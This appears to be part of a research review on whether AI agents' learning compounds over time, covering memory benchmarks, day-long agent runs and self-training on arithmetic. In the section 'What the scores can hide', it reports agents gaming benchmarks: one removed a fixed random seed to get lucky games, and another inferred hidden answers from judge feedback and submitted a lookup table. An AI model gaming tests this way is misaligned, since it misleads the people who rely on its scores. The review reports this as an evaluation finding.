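### New tasks in a familiar setting

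A fairer test of memory uses new tasks that have something in common. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of such tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which has obscure names and inconsistent formats, such as some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. It should need fewer once it has learned the layout. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

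Asawa and colleagues compare each system with a copy whose memory is erased before every task. They divide the difference in score by the gap between the copy's score and the maximum. For example, if the maximum is 1 and a system scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.6, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, gained 25.4%.

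Most of the more elaborate methods of storing experience did no better than this, and several did worse. The table compares five of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Share of possible gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which saves facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Codex, a coding agent that shortens its history as it grows | 14.6% | $27.20 |
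| ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after each task | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 had the same gain as plain context, although its total score was lower. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on the benchmark, Asawa (2026) pointed out that the sequences were of medium length and may not have been long enough to expose the limits of plain context.

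The best system's learning curves varied widely across domains. In sales forecasting, it had a clear lead over the memoryless version by the third of 12 rounds, and the lead then held steady. In radio monitoring, the lead grew as the system mapped the transmitters, but there were only 13 channels to find. In the database task, memory mostly prevented the scores of zero that the memoryless version often got. The system had almost no lead in poker, in work on a codebase, or in a series of medical studies. The gain per task rose in some domains while there was still something to discover, but it did not keep accelerating in any of them.

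Memory could also lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 115 at poker with a notepad and 317 without it. The strongest models weren't reliably the best learners. With the whole history in context, Sonnet gained 25.4% and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, which doesn't fit the correlation that Tu and colleagues found.

### Tasks that build on one another

Experience should be most likely to compound where later work draws directly on earlier work. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks of this kind, each with five levels. In one of them, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in the newer version, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter. At the third level, it adapts a fix to the old design and tests it. It then has to get the result through a security review and, finally, write corrections for customers who have already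 bought the chips.

An agent must pass each level to unlock the next, and a submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. Checklists average 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. The 17 configurations tested combine eleven models with four harnesses. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the harnesses could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. Each configuration took the whole exam twice, the first time with one submission per level. The second time, an agent that failed received feedback on which category of the checklist it had failed, and could revise its work and submit again.

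Feedback and revision raised the share of levels passed in 16 of the 17 configurations, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, went from passing 42.2% of levels to 47.7%, and from passing all five levels in 20.0% of tasks to 23.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 in the same harness gained the most, rising from 27.0% to 40.2% of levels and from 8 complete tasks to 23.

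These gains measure the combined effect of feedback and a second chance. The exam had no run in which the stored notes were erased between tasks, so we can't tell from it how much the notes contributed. With the same six models and revision allowed, the harness Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels and the harness OpenClaw 16.8%, so the choice of harness mattered, but harnesses differ in many ways besides memory.

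The results by level are more relevant to compounding. The median gain from revision shrank from 7.5 percentage points at the second level to 3.3 at the fifth, but relative to the earlier pass rate it grew from 22.5% to 75%. Agents could produce most of this relative growth without learning any faster at later levels. To pass the fifth level, an agent has to pass all five in a row, so a constant improvement at each level multiplies. If revision multiplied the chance of passing each level by 1.107, the pass rate would rise by 22.5% at the second level (1.107² = 1.225) and by 66% at the fifth (1.107⁵ = 1.66).

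The agent's chance of passing a level once it has reached it follows a similar pattern. With revision allowed, the median was 55% at the second level and 80% at the fifth, even though the checklists had become longer. Experience from earlier levels may have helped. But the tasks that reached the fifth level were also the ones that suited the agent best, since it had already passed four levels of each. The median number of tasks behind these rates also fell, from 75 to 14, and in 8 of the 17 configurations at least one later level had a lower rate than the second. We therefore can't tell from the exam whether the gain from experience rose, held steady or fell.

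### Notes that lead to better notes

The systems described so far mostly judge each note by its own usefulness, but a note can also be valuable because it leads to better notes later. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoLib, a system designed around this possibility.

For each problem, EvoLib draws several samples of notes from its library, and the model writes a solution with each. The model then scores its own solutions, for example by running the code on tests it has written itself. From the best solution it extracts reusable skills and warnings about mistakes, and merges them with similar entries already in the library. Finally, it works out how much each of the notes it used had helped:

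future information gain = log(average score with the note) − log(average score without it)

If solutions written with a note score 0.6 on average and those written without it score 0.4, the note's value is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. EvoLib averages these values over many problems and draws the high-scoring notes more often. It draws older, narrower notes less often as more general ones outscore them. Skills also get credit when the solutions that contain them score above the average for that problem.

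Xu and colleagues tested EvoLib on mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks, and found that it beat two other memory systems, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, with the same amount of computing. The explainer *Microsoft's EvoLib* adds that EvoLib's performance also rose faster than the other methods' as computing increased, and that the order of the tasks made little difference.

EvoLib is the most promising of these designs for compounding, but its results don't show that compounding happens. The curves plot performance against the amount of computation used. EvoLib can retry a problem and keep its best answer, so rising scores reflect both repeated attempts and lessons from other problems. They don't show whether those lessons help more on the hundredth new problem than on the tenth. EvoLib's rules for writing and weighting notes also stay fixed, unlike those of agents that rewrite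 their own harness.

### A proposed scaling law for memory

*Memory scaling law* is the name that *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives to a proposed formula for how far stored experience can take a fixed model:

excess error ≈ the largest of a·x^(−α)

Excess error is the error above the level that would remain no matter how much memory the model had. The formula has one term for each of four resources: the experience collected, the space to store it, the amount the model reads per question, and the work done to maintain the store. In each term, x is the amount of the resource, and a and α are constants. The scarcest resource limits improvement, so adding storage stops helping once the model can't read enough of what it has stored.

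Even if this power law is right, the error would fall exponentially over time only if experience and the other limiting resources grew exponentially too.

The evidence for the law is thin. The smooth curves that illustrate it come from formulas with chosen constants, and the paper's measurements are small tests with one 30-billion-parameter model. In one test, the model answered questions about long conversations. Letting it read 2,048 tokens per question instead of 512 raised its score by 3.8 points when the store held the full history, but by only 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of that history. This fits the idea that storage and reading limit each other, but the test measures recall and doesn't vary how much experience the agent has had.

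Another test did vary experience, with discouraging results. The model answered the same 50 questions with memories from more and more training dialogues. After 64 dialogues, it scored 7.1 points higher than a version that had been reset, but it was 10.4 points behind after 128 and 13.9 points behind after 256. The paper's theory allows for a decline when an agent's tasks come to need more information than its store can hold. That doesn't easily explain this decline, because the questions stayed the same and the store was less than half full. Tidying the store at regular intervals cut its size roughly in half but still left the agent worse off at the end. For now the law is a hypothesis, and its constants still have to be measured.

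### Why the gains level off

A note improves an agent's work only if it stays in the store, the agent finds and uses it, and it is right for the task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that the weakest of these steps limits the improvement. A bigger store can make a note more likely to stay but the agent less likely to find and use it.

The limited context becomes a problem early because a long history takes up space and makes the relevant part harder for the model to find, but shortening it can remove something important. Tu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 either its full record of earlier attempts or one of two compressed versions. On 30 competition math problems, the model scored 60% with the full record and 50% and 57% with the compressed ones. The differences are only one to three problems, but the full record also did better on a larger coding test.

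Searching a store of notes avoids the problem of space, but the search gets harder as the store grows. A system that retrieves ten notes at a time sees a tenth of a store of 100 notes, but only a thousandth of a store of 10,000. A larger store will also contain more notes that look relevant but aren't. The system can therefore stop using an old lesson that is still in the store.

Sometimes an agent finds a note and ignores it. In one medical study in *Continual Learning Bench*, the agent had to estimate survival for groups of patients, including 28 groups whose defining variables were missing from the current data. It had useful evidence about these groups from earlier studies, but it decided that they belonged to a different kind of study and gave all 28 the same estimates.

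Notes can also be wrong from the start, or become wrong later. In the sales task, an agent decided from a single overall score that it had predicted too many sales of king-size beds in New York, so it forecast no growth at all. The next score was slightly lower, and the agent then forecast growth of about 16% a year, although the two scores together suggested something in between. Bad feedback makes the problem worse. When Tu and colleagues told the model o4-mini that every answer it gave was correct, its best score on the 30 competition problems was 73%, compared with 91% when it judged its own work. When the world changes, as the database did, a note that was right causes errors until the agent notices the change.

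Gains would level off even with perfect notes, because common situations tend to come up first. Suppose each kind of situation needs one note, and the second most common kind comes up a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A note on the most common kind would then cover 61% of an agent's work. The next nine notes would add 33 percentage points, and the 90 after that would add only 5.

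An agent could escape this pattern if each lesson applied to many kinds of situation, including new ones, so systems such as EvoLib merge specific notes into general ones. But Xu and colleagues point out that merging can combine lessons from tasks that only look alike, and that repeated rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson holds. For example, "Convert the price from cents" is correct for electronics in the product database, but if the note omits "for electronics", an agent that follows it will get every other price wrong by a factor of 100. Training the lessons into the weights would avoid the limits of context and search, but would make an overly broad lesson harder to find and correct.

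## Learning curves from day-long runs in text-based work

A stored lesson is wasted if the next task doesn't need it. This problem is much smaller when an agent spends a whole day on one large task, because most of what it builds or learns early on can still be useful later. If learning in deployment compounds within a task, the agent's score should rise faster and faster over the day.

ByteDance Seed built *EdgeBench* to record such learning curves. Its 134 tasks include rebuilding large programs, proving theorems in Lean, fitting models to scientific data, scheduling factory jobs, auditing insurance claims and playing text adventures. For the tasks with recorded effort, human experts needed 57 hours on average and up to 320. The benchmark excludes tasks that are mainly visual, so most of the work is done in text.

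The agent gets feedback from tests and simulations, which it can run in its own workspace without limit. It can also submit its work to a judge, a separate program with hidden tests, which returns a score, verdicts or diagnostics. The harness also scores a snapshot of the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the curves include progress that the agent hasn't submitted. If the agent tries to stop early, the harness tells it to continue.

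*EdgeBench* ran five models on every task three times, for 12 hours each time, producing 402 curves per model. Including some longer runs, the study covers about 38,000 hours of interaction. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so agents could retain what they learned only in their context or files. The table shows the average of the best scores reached so far, out of 100.

| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
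|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

All five models were still improving at the end of their runs, but much more slowly than at the start. Running longer also helped less than using a better model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower after 12 hours than Opus did after two.

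### The fitted curve

The researchers fitted each model's average with the log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, and t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling. The steepness β determines how fast the odds grow, where the odds are the score divided by its distance from the ceiling. Each doubling of time multiplies the odds by 2^β, so they double when β is 1 and rise by about 41% when β is 0.5.

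The curve fits the scores very closely. R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, was at least 0.997 for every model, and at least 0.993 in longer runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. The forecast was worst for GPT-5.4, whose runs had more service interruptions in the second half.

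A high R² is weak evidence for any particular curve, because many curves with three adjustable numbers can follow a smooth line that rises and flattens. *EdgeBench* therefore compared several. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, and three other S-shaped curves had errors of 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404. A straight line against the logarithm of time did clearly worse, at 0.717. This shows that growth slows even on a logarithmic time axis, but the four S-shaped curves fit too similarly to tell which is right. The paper acknowledges this and prefers the log-sigmoid because of a theory about how agents make progress.

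### Where the curve could come from

In the theory, a task's score is the sum of many small units, such as tests to pass or lemmas to prove. Each unit is either locked or unlocked, and x is the share of the agent's reachable score that is unlocked.

Solved parts help with unsolved ones. A program that runs makes it possible to find its bugs, and a proved lemma can shorten the next proof. The theory assumes that each locked unit opens at a rate proportional to the help it gets from units that are already open. It also assumes that this help is well mixed, so that any large group of solved units helps any large group of unsolved ones about equally. Total progress then depends on two quantities, the share that can give help, x, and the share that can still receive it, 1 − x:

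dx/du = βx(1 − x)

Here u measures how far into the task's difficulty the agent has got. If u were the number of hours, this would be the S-shaped curve of a spreading epidemic. While x is small, 1 − x is close to 1, so the rate of progress is proportional to the progress already made, and growth is exponential.

But the theory also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a constant factor. Suppose that factor is ten and the first level takes an hour. The second level then takes ten hours and the third a hundred. An agent that searches at a steady rate therefore reaches a difficulty that grows with the logarithm of time. Replacing u by ln t gives

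dx/d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) and integrating gives ln(x/(1 − x)) = β ln(t/t_mid), so the odds x/(1 − x) equal (t/t_mid)^β. Solving for x and multiplying by S_max gives the log-sigmoid.

The log-sigmoid curve describes average performance over many tasks. Performance on a single task with a few large units would rise in jumps. The average over many such tasks follows one log-sigmoid only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. If the tasks have severe bottlenecks, or fall into groups where learning one group doesn't improve performance on the others, the theory predicts other shapes, such as long plateaus or several bends.

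The theory's most important assumption for compounding is that the agent searches at a steady rate. In the theory, solved parts can make other parts easier, but the agent can't get faster at searching. If its search speed doubled every hour, the difficulty it could reach would rise in proportion to time, and early growth would be exponential after all.

### Why the curve is never exponential in hours

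Long before the midpoint, the curve is close to the power law S_max × (t/t_mid)^β. If β is 1, an agent a hundredth of the way to the midpoint has reached about 1% of its ceiling, and doubling the time brings it to about 2%.

The log-sigmoid's growth per hour, as a fraction of the current score, is β(1 − x)/t. This fraction would be constant if growth were exponential, but it always falls because t rises and 1 − x shrinks.

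The early power law also corresponds to a value of p, the exponent in the equation dC/dt = kCᵖ that measures compounding. If the score grows as t^β, its speed of growth is proportional to the score raised to the power 1 − 1/β, which is p. A β of 2 gives a p of 0.5. A β of 1 gives a p of 0, which means the growing difficulty exactly cancels the help from solved parts. No finite β gives the p of 1 that exponential growth requires.

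Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be close to the case with no compounding. A ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 1 reproduce all six of its scores in the table to within half a point. With that ceiling, its odds were 2.4 after two hours, 4.9 after four and 9.6 after eight, roughly doubling each time the hours doubled. Its score rose by 6.7 points between two and four hours and by 4.1 between four and eight. An exponential through its scores at two and four hours would have reached 62.8 at eight hours and 86.2 at twelve, but Opus scored 49.8 and 51.3 at those times.

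These six scores all come from after the midpoint, so they provide little evidence about the first half hour. Comparing the curves doesn't settle whether early growth was exponential, because growth as a fraction of the score falls from the start in every curve the researchers tried. A brief exponential phase at the beginning therefore remains possible. After hour two, the scores alone show the slowdown. Opus's score grew by 17% in the next two hours, then by 5%, 4%, 2% and 1%.

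GLM-5.1 slowed the least. It gained 4.4 points between two and four hours and 4.5 between four and eight. Even its score rose by only about the same amount with each doubling of time, so each gain took twice as long as the one before.

### Runs by other teams

The closest thing to a replication is *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026). They ran their own 120-billion-parameter model on 49 of the benchmark's public tasks and fitted the same curve to the averages. A single agent reached half of its fitted ceiling after 18 minutes, so it spent nearly all of its 12 hours in the slow part of the curve.

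Zarov and colleagues also let one agent act as a chief executive that could hire copies of the same model and coordinate them through a message board. On a 100-point scale, the single agent finished at 18.5. The final scores were 19.2 with up to two hired agents, 19.8 with up to four, and 18.1 with up to eight. The groups started more slowly because they had to hire and plan. Zarov and colleagues advise caution about such small differences, which offer little support for the idea that a group learns ever faster by pooling the experience of many copies.

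Other benchmarks mostly show gains that shrink over time, though how quickly depends on the agent. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), agents designed electronic circuits, and raising the time limit from two hours to six added 14 to 20 percentage points for each of five configurations. The researchers call this consistent with ByteDance's results. But when they varied how much reasoning one model did, only runs at the two highest settings improved after two hours. At the lowest setting, the agent made its last change to the circuit within the first hour in every failed run.

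*Into the Unknown* (2026) found no evidence that longer runs on open research problems led to better work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 ran longest, with a median of 19.5 hours, and was among the weakest of nine agents. Each agent mostly decided how long to work, so this pattern may only show that weak agents are slow. METR (2026) expects agents' learning curves to flatten more than people's on most tasks today.

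### Learning or luck

The curves don't establish that the agents were learning at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, reanalysed the public scores with a curve for repeated attempts:

S(t) = S_max × (1 − ε^(t/T))

The retry curve shows how the expected score would rise if an agent made one independent attempt every T hours and each failed with the same probability ε. Liu and colleagues fitted both this curve and the log-sigmoid to the scores at two and four hours, drawing partly on results from similar tasks, and used them to predict the later scores of 252 task-model pairs. At 12 hours, the median error was 10.7% for the retry curve and 10.9% for the log-sigmoid. Neither curve was more accurate at every time they checked.

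Averaging over tasks makes it even harder to tell learning from luck. Suppose an agent learns nothing and solves each task at a constant hourly rate, and that these rates follow an exponential distribution, with many hard tasks and few easy ones. The expected share of tasks solved by time t is then t/(t + c), where c is one divided by the average rate. This is a log-sigmoid with a β of 1 and a midpoint of c, the same kind of curve that fits Opus's average. The smooth curve is therefore consistent with the theory that solved parts help the agent solve others, but also with solved parts giving no help.

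The comparison with restarts is better evidence. On 17 tasks, Opus scored 43.0 points in continuous 12-hour runs, compared with 36.1 for the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous runs were also ahead throughout, compared with the expected best of as many attempts as would fit in the same time. The retry model can't explain that lead, since both conditions had the same total time.

The continuous run's 6.9-point lead combines lessons learned with unfinished work carried forward, and only the lessons could help with a different task. The run kept its files as well as its experience. An agent that has built half a compiler by hour two can build the other half, while a restarted one has to begin again. Each two-hour attempt also included its own feedback and revisions, so the score of 36.1 already reflects some learning.

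In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from two other benchmarks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE, and found a similar advantage in continuing a run over restarting it. Replacing a working run with a fresh one after a tenth of the allowed time lowered the final score by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. Even an AutoLab run that had gone 30% of its time without improving scored 6.2 points higher than a fresh one. Restarts helped mainly when the agent had given up early and left time unused.

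Their data also allow a more direct test of compounding. If progress speeds up further progress, a run that gets ahead should pull further away from other runs of the same model on the same task. Zheng and colleagues found instead that a run 10 points behind gained more than the others over the next tenth of the time, by 2.4 points on AutoLab and 3.0 on FrontierSWE. A common ceiling would produce some of this catching up, but a weaker effect remained among runs well below the top scores.

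### More context and fresh contexts

An agent might fail to build on its experience because its context is too small to hold enough of that experience. *EdgeBench* tested this by running Opus on 42 tasks with a context of either 200,000 or one million tokens, keeping the files and harness the same. The longer context raised scores by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. If the extra memory had allowed learning to compound, this advantage should have grown.

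In a smaller test, the researchers repeatedly closed the agent's session and started a new one in the same workspace. Each session lasted at most two hours, and the agent kept a progress file for the next one. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with repeated restarts and 42.6 with one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. The results varied a lot between tasks, and some averages rest on fewer than three runs. Still, the files seem to have preserved most of the information the agent needed from earlier sessions.

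A long context may even slow an agent's progress. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents worked in parallel on optimisation problems, and on one programming contest task their average best score rose by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Progress also slowed when agents could communicate. A communicating team gained just 1.4% from 30 more proposals per agent when the sessions continued, but clearing the agents' context restarted progress. On another task, a team whose context was cleared this way finished 15% above the parallel agents.

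This fits with the restart experiments if the valuable part of a long run is its files and working solution. An agent that loses those has to rebuild them, whereas losing the transcript of its earlier reasoning can free it from an approach that has stopped working. The results suggest that some of the flattening comes from how agents handle their history and that better harnesses could delay it, but none of these experiments shows progress that keeps accelerating after a fresh start.

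### What the scores can hide

An agent's best score so far can never fall, so it can hide a decline in the agent's latest work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) followed four three-day runs. In one, 60 additional hours made the agent's model worse on unseen data, which a curve of best scores on that data would have hidden. The largest success in the four runs came from a single idea, which the agent stumbled on well into its run, of using one model's output as the starting point for a specialised solver.

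An agent's best score can also rise without any gain in skill. While testing a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, ByteDance's researchers saw an agent remove a fixed random seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of a lucky game. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. On a fluid dynamics task, another agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from the reported errors, then got a perfect score with a lookup table. The best physics model that didn't use those answers scored 0.165 out of 1. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks and limited the information the judge returned, but they acknowledge that these measures can't stop every such strategy.

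Best scores often stop changing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports 12-hour runs, on the same benchmark, in which the system also edited its own harness. Of ten series of scores from these runs, nine did not change between the last two checkpoints, and the other rose by 0.1.

Averages hide runs in which the score stays flat for hours and then jumps. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the signal of two merging black holes from detector data, and only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score stayed near 52 until the agent used the judge's feedback to identify its main weakness, which was its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation. It worked on those between hours four and five, and the score rose to 59.7. Later it fixed the waveform from one detector and reached 67.0. Over a short stretch, such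 a run can appear to be improving faster than exponentially or to have stopped improving. *EdgeBench* includes tasks with steady gains, early plateaus and late breakthroughs, and its smooth law appears only when these are averaged.

The curves can flatten for reasons other than slower learning. On AutoLab, Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of the flattening to agents that had stopped working. ByteDance's harness prevents agents from stopping, which removes most of this problem. Even so, on the public tasks, only 31% to 43% of each model's gain between hours two and twelve came after hour six, compared with the 60% expected from steady growth.

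The 100-point limit on scores can't be the main reason the curves flatten, because the models in the table leveled off far below 100, and at different scores on the same tasks. The fitted ceiling seems to depend mostly on what a given model can do with a given harness.

That ceiling can also be very uncertain. GLM-5.1's six scores lie within half a point of two different log-sigmoids, one with a ceiling of 50 and a midpoint of 1.7 hours, and the other with a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint of 68 hours. After 72 hours, the first curve predicts a score of about 44 and the second about 50. Opus's scores bend more sharply, so they fit a narrower range of ceilings. But even a well-determined ceiling applies only to the period that the researchers observed. *EdgeBench* warns that longer runs could open up parts of a task that were previously out of reach, which would raise the ceiling.

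## Experiments in which models train on their own answers

Limited context and poor search would matter less if an agent's lessons went into its weights. Self-training does this by having the model answer a batch of problems, train on the answers that pass a filter, and repeat the process, often on harder problems.

A model that trains on its own answers can keep improving only if it sometimes solves problems slightly harder than those it has trained on. Its improvement compounds if each round of training also lets it improve more in the next round.

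### Longer and longer sums

Lee and colleagues published the clearest report of exponential gains from self-training. Their main model had only 14 million weights. It first trained on two million correct additions of numbers up to 16 digits long, written backwards so that the model could work upwards from the units. In each later round, the model solved 50,000 new problems that were one digit longer, then trained on its own answers along with all the earlier data. Although the researchers didn't filter these answers, the model learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

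This growth was linear because the schedule added one digit per round. The evidence for faster growth is the number of lengths beyond its training that the model could handle with over 99% accuracy, which rose roughly linearly from round to round. The researchers inferred that later rounds could safely add several lengths at once, which "could lead to exponential improvements".

Whether the growth would be exponential depends on why the safe range widens. If the model can always handle numbers 20% longer than those it has trained on, and each round uses that whole range, the length grows exponentially, by 20% per round. The model then gets from 16 digits to 100 in about ten rounds instead of 84. If instead each completed round widens the range by one digit, whatever the length, the length grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, which is a power law. The one-digit schedule can't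 distinguish the two cases, because length and the number of completed rounds rise together.

The researchers also tried a faster schedule, in which each round included every new length that the model could already handle. The model then reached long inputs in fewer rounds in addition, multiplication and copying strings of digits. With the ordinary schedule, it mastered 6-by-6-digit products by round 7, 9-by-9 by round 31 and 10-by-10 by round 41. With the faster schedule, it reached 10-by-10 in 19 rounds. But the model had started from 5-by-5 products, so the length of the numbers doubled only once, which is too little to tell exponential growth from other kinds of accelerating growth.

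The length of problem the model could solve may therefore have grown exponentially with the number of training rounds. But the faster schedule used the model's accuracy on test problems with known answers to decide which lengths were safe, and developers usually lack that information. Later rounds also needed more computing. Each round had the same number of training steps, so once the problems are long, doubling their length at least doubles the computing a round needs. If length grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so does the computing per round, and length grows at best about linearly with total computing.

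### How mistakes spread

Training on unfiltered answers worked for backwards addition because nearly all the answers were right. Addition in the ordinary order is harder for these models, since the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last digits. Without filtering, performance on it collapsed after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Mistakes in one round's training data make the model worse at the next length of problem, and its answers at that length become the next round's training data.

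Simple filters prevented the avalanche of errors. The researchers noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, the model was still more than 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

Multiplication also needed a majority vote. The researchers trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. After seven rounds without filtering, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit products was 13.7%, while with both filters it was nearly perfect.

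The vote works well because a long product can be wrong in many ways, so separately trained models rarely make the same mistake. Voting helped less when all five models trained on the same self-generated data. Generating five times as many answers without filtering them made the results worse.

When the researchers planted artificial errors in the training data, the model also tolerated more of them at round 20 than at round 5. Along with the widening safe range, this is evidence that earlier learning made later learning easier. However, the model's accuracy on problems it had once answered wrongly fell as training continued, probably because it was memorising the wrong answers.

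### Why arithmetic favours the result

Addition problems get harder in even steps as the numbers gain digits, and a short program can generate unlimited problems of any length. The same column-by-column procedure solves them all, so longer sums mainly require more steps and greater reliability. As with other long tasks, sums about six times as long require an error rate per digit about six times lower to keep the same overall accuracy.

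The model learned something close to the real procedure for addition. After ten rounds of training on backwards addition, it could carry a one through 20 digits in a row, a run of carries that almost never occurs in randomly chosen sums. The method also worked on mazes, where models that had learned paths of up to 9 steps went on to find paths of 30, with a vote among three models used to filter the answers.

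But the researchers had to find a way to make the problems harder in steps the model could manage. The method worked for multiplication only when the intermediate results were written out, because without them the model couldn't solve even slightly longer problems. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a measure of difficulty comparable to problem length for mathematics in general or for ordinary language. For example, a student who has mastered algebra can't get to calculus by solving longer equations.

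### The gap between generating and verifying

On problems without such a scale, self-training depends heavily on whether a model can recognise good answers better than it can produce them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference, which they call the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

For example, Qwen-1.5 7B, a model with seven billion weights, got 53.2% of its answers to school mathematics problems right. Among the answers it judged correct, 57.2% were right, so the gap was about 4 percentage points. If training makes the model's answers resemble the ones it accepted, its accuracy rises by roughly the size of the gap. Once the gap is zero, repeating the process doesn't raise accuracy further.

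Song and colleagues ran the loop on four models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest. Some of the early gain was superficial, because the two smaller models improved partly by learning to put their answers in the required format.

A simple example shows why the gap can close so early. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and its checks catch 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Filtering those out leaves 80 answers, of which 75% are right. If the model learns to match that accuracy by training on the filtered answers, its remaining mistakes are the kind its checks miss, so a second round can't remove them. If the checks instead caught half of the remaining mistakes each round, accuracy would rise to 86%, then 92%, and continue towards 100%. Repeated gains therefore require checks that can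 catch mistakes they missed in earlier rounds.

The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. This narrowing disappeared when the researchers used the true answers to filter the models' answers. It remained when the 72-billion-weight model, a stronger but imperfect verifier, checked the 7-billion-weight model's answers.

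The gap varies greatly between tasks. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every model tested, since a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for checking it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, only the largest models had a substantial gap. One of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points. In mathematics, with some checking methods, models pretrained with more computing corrected a larger share of their remaining errors in one round. Song and colleagues found no sign that this advantage lets larger models keep improving for more rounds.

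### Attempts to keep the gap open

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) partly qualifies the earlier finding about facts. The researchers trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Further training usually closed this gap, but training on unrelated facts could reopen it, because the models lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to recognise them. While a model can recognise an answer but not produce it, self-training could perhaps strengthen or recover the half-learned fact. It still couldn't supply facts that the model had never seen.

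Developers can also train the verifier. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights practised checking answers as well as producing them. Its average accuracy on mathematics rose from 20.2% to 22.7%, and it did better than when trained only to produce answers. This supports the idea that better checking can lead to better answers, but the gain is small and doesn't show that the two abilities can keep improving each other.

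A perfect verifier would leave no mistakes undetected. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested self-training with such a verifier. A model with four billion weights received two examples of a text being transformed, such as a name being shortened, and had to write a program that did the same to other texts. An exact checker ran each program, and only programs that worked on new examples went into the training data. Strozzi trained the model for two rounds, repeated the whole process four times, and measured how many tasks the model could solve in at least one of eight attempts.

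On the easier tasks, the first round added 7.2 percentage points on average and the second added 1.9. On the harder ones, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The gain shrank in all four runs, on both sets of tasks.

Strozzi also compared the trained model with the original at a larger number of attempts:

| Tasks | Model | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Original | 46.0% | 68.0% |
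| Easier | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Original | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

In all four runs, the trained model was ahead with eight attempts, but the original was ahead with 64. Strozzi concludes that self-training made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but didn't help it find new ones. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that variety didn't fall when they used true answers. Strozzi argues that even correct training data pushes a model towards the solutions it already finds most often, so a perfect verifier may not always prevent this loss of variety.

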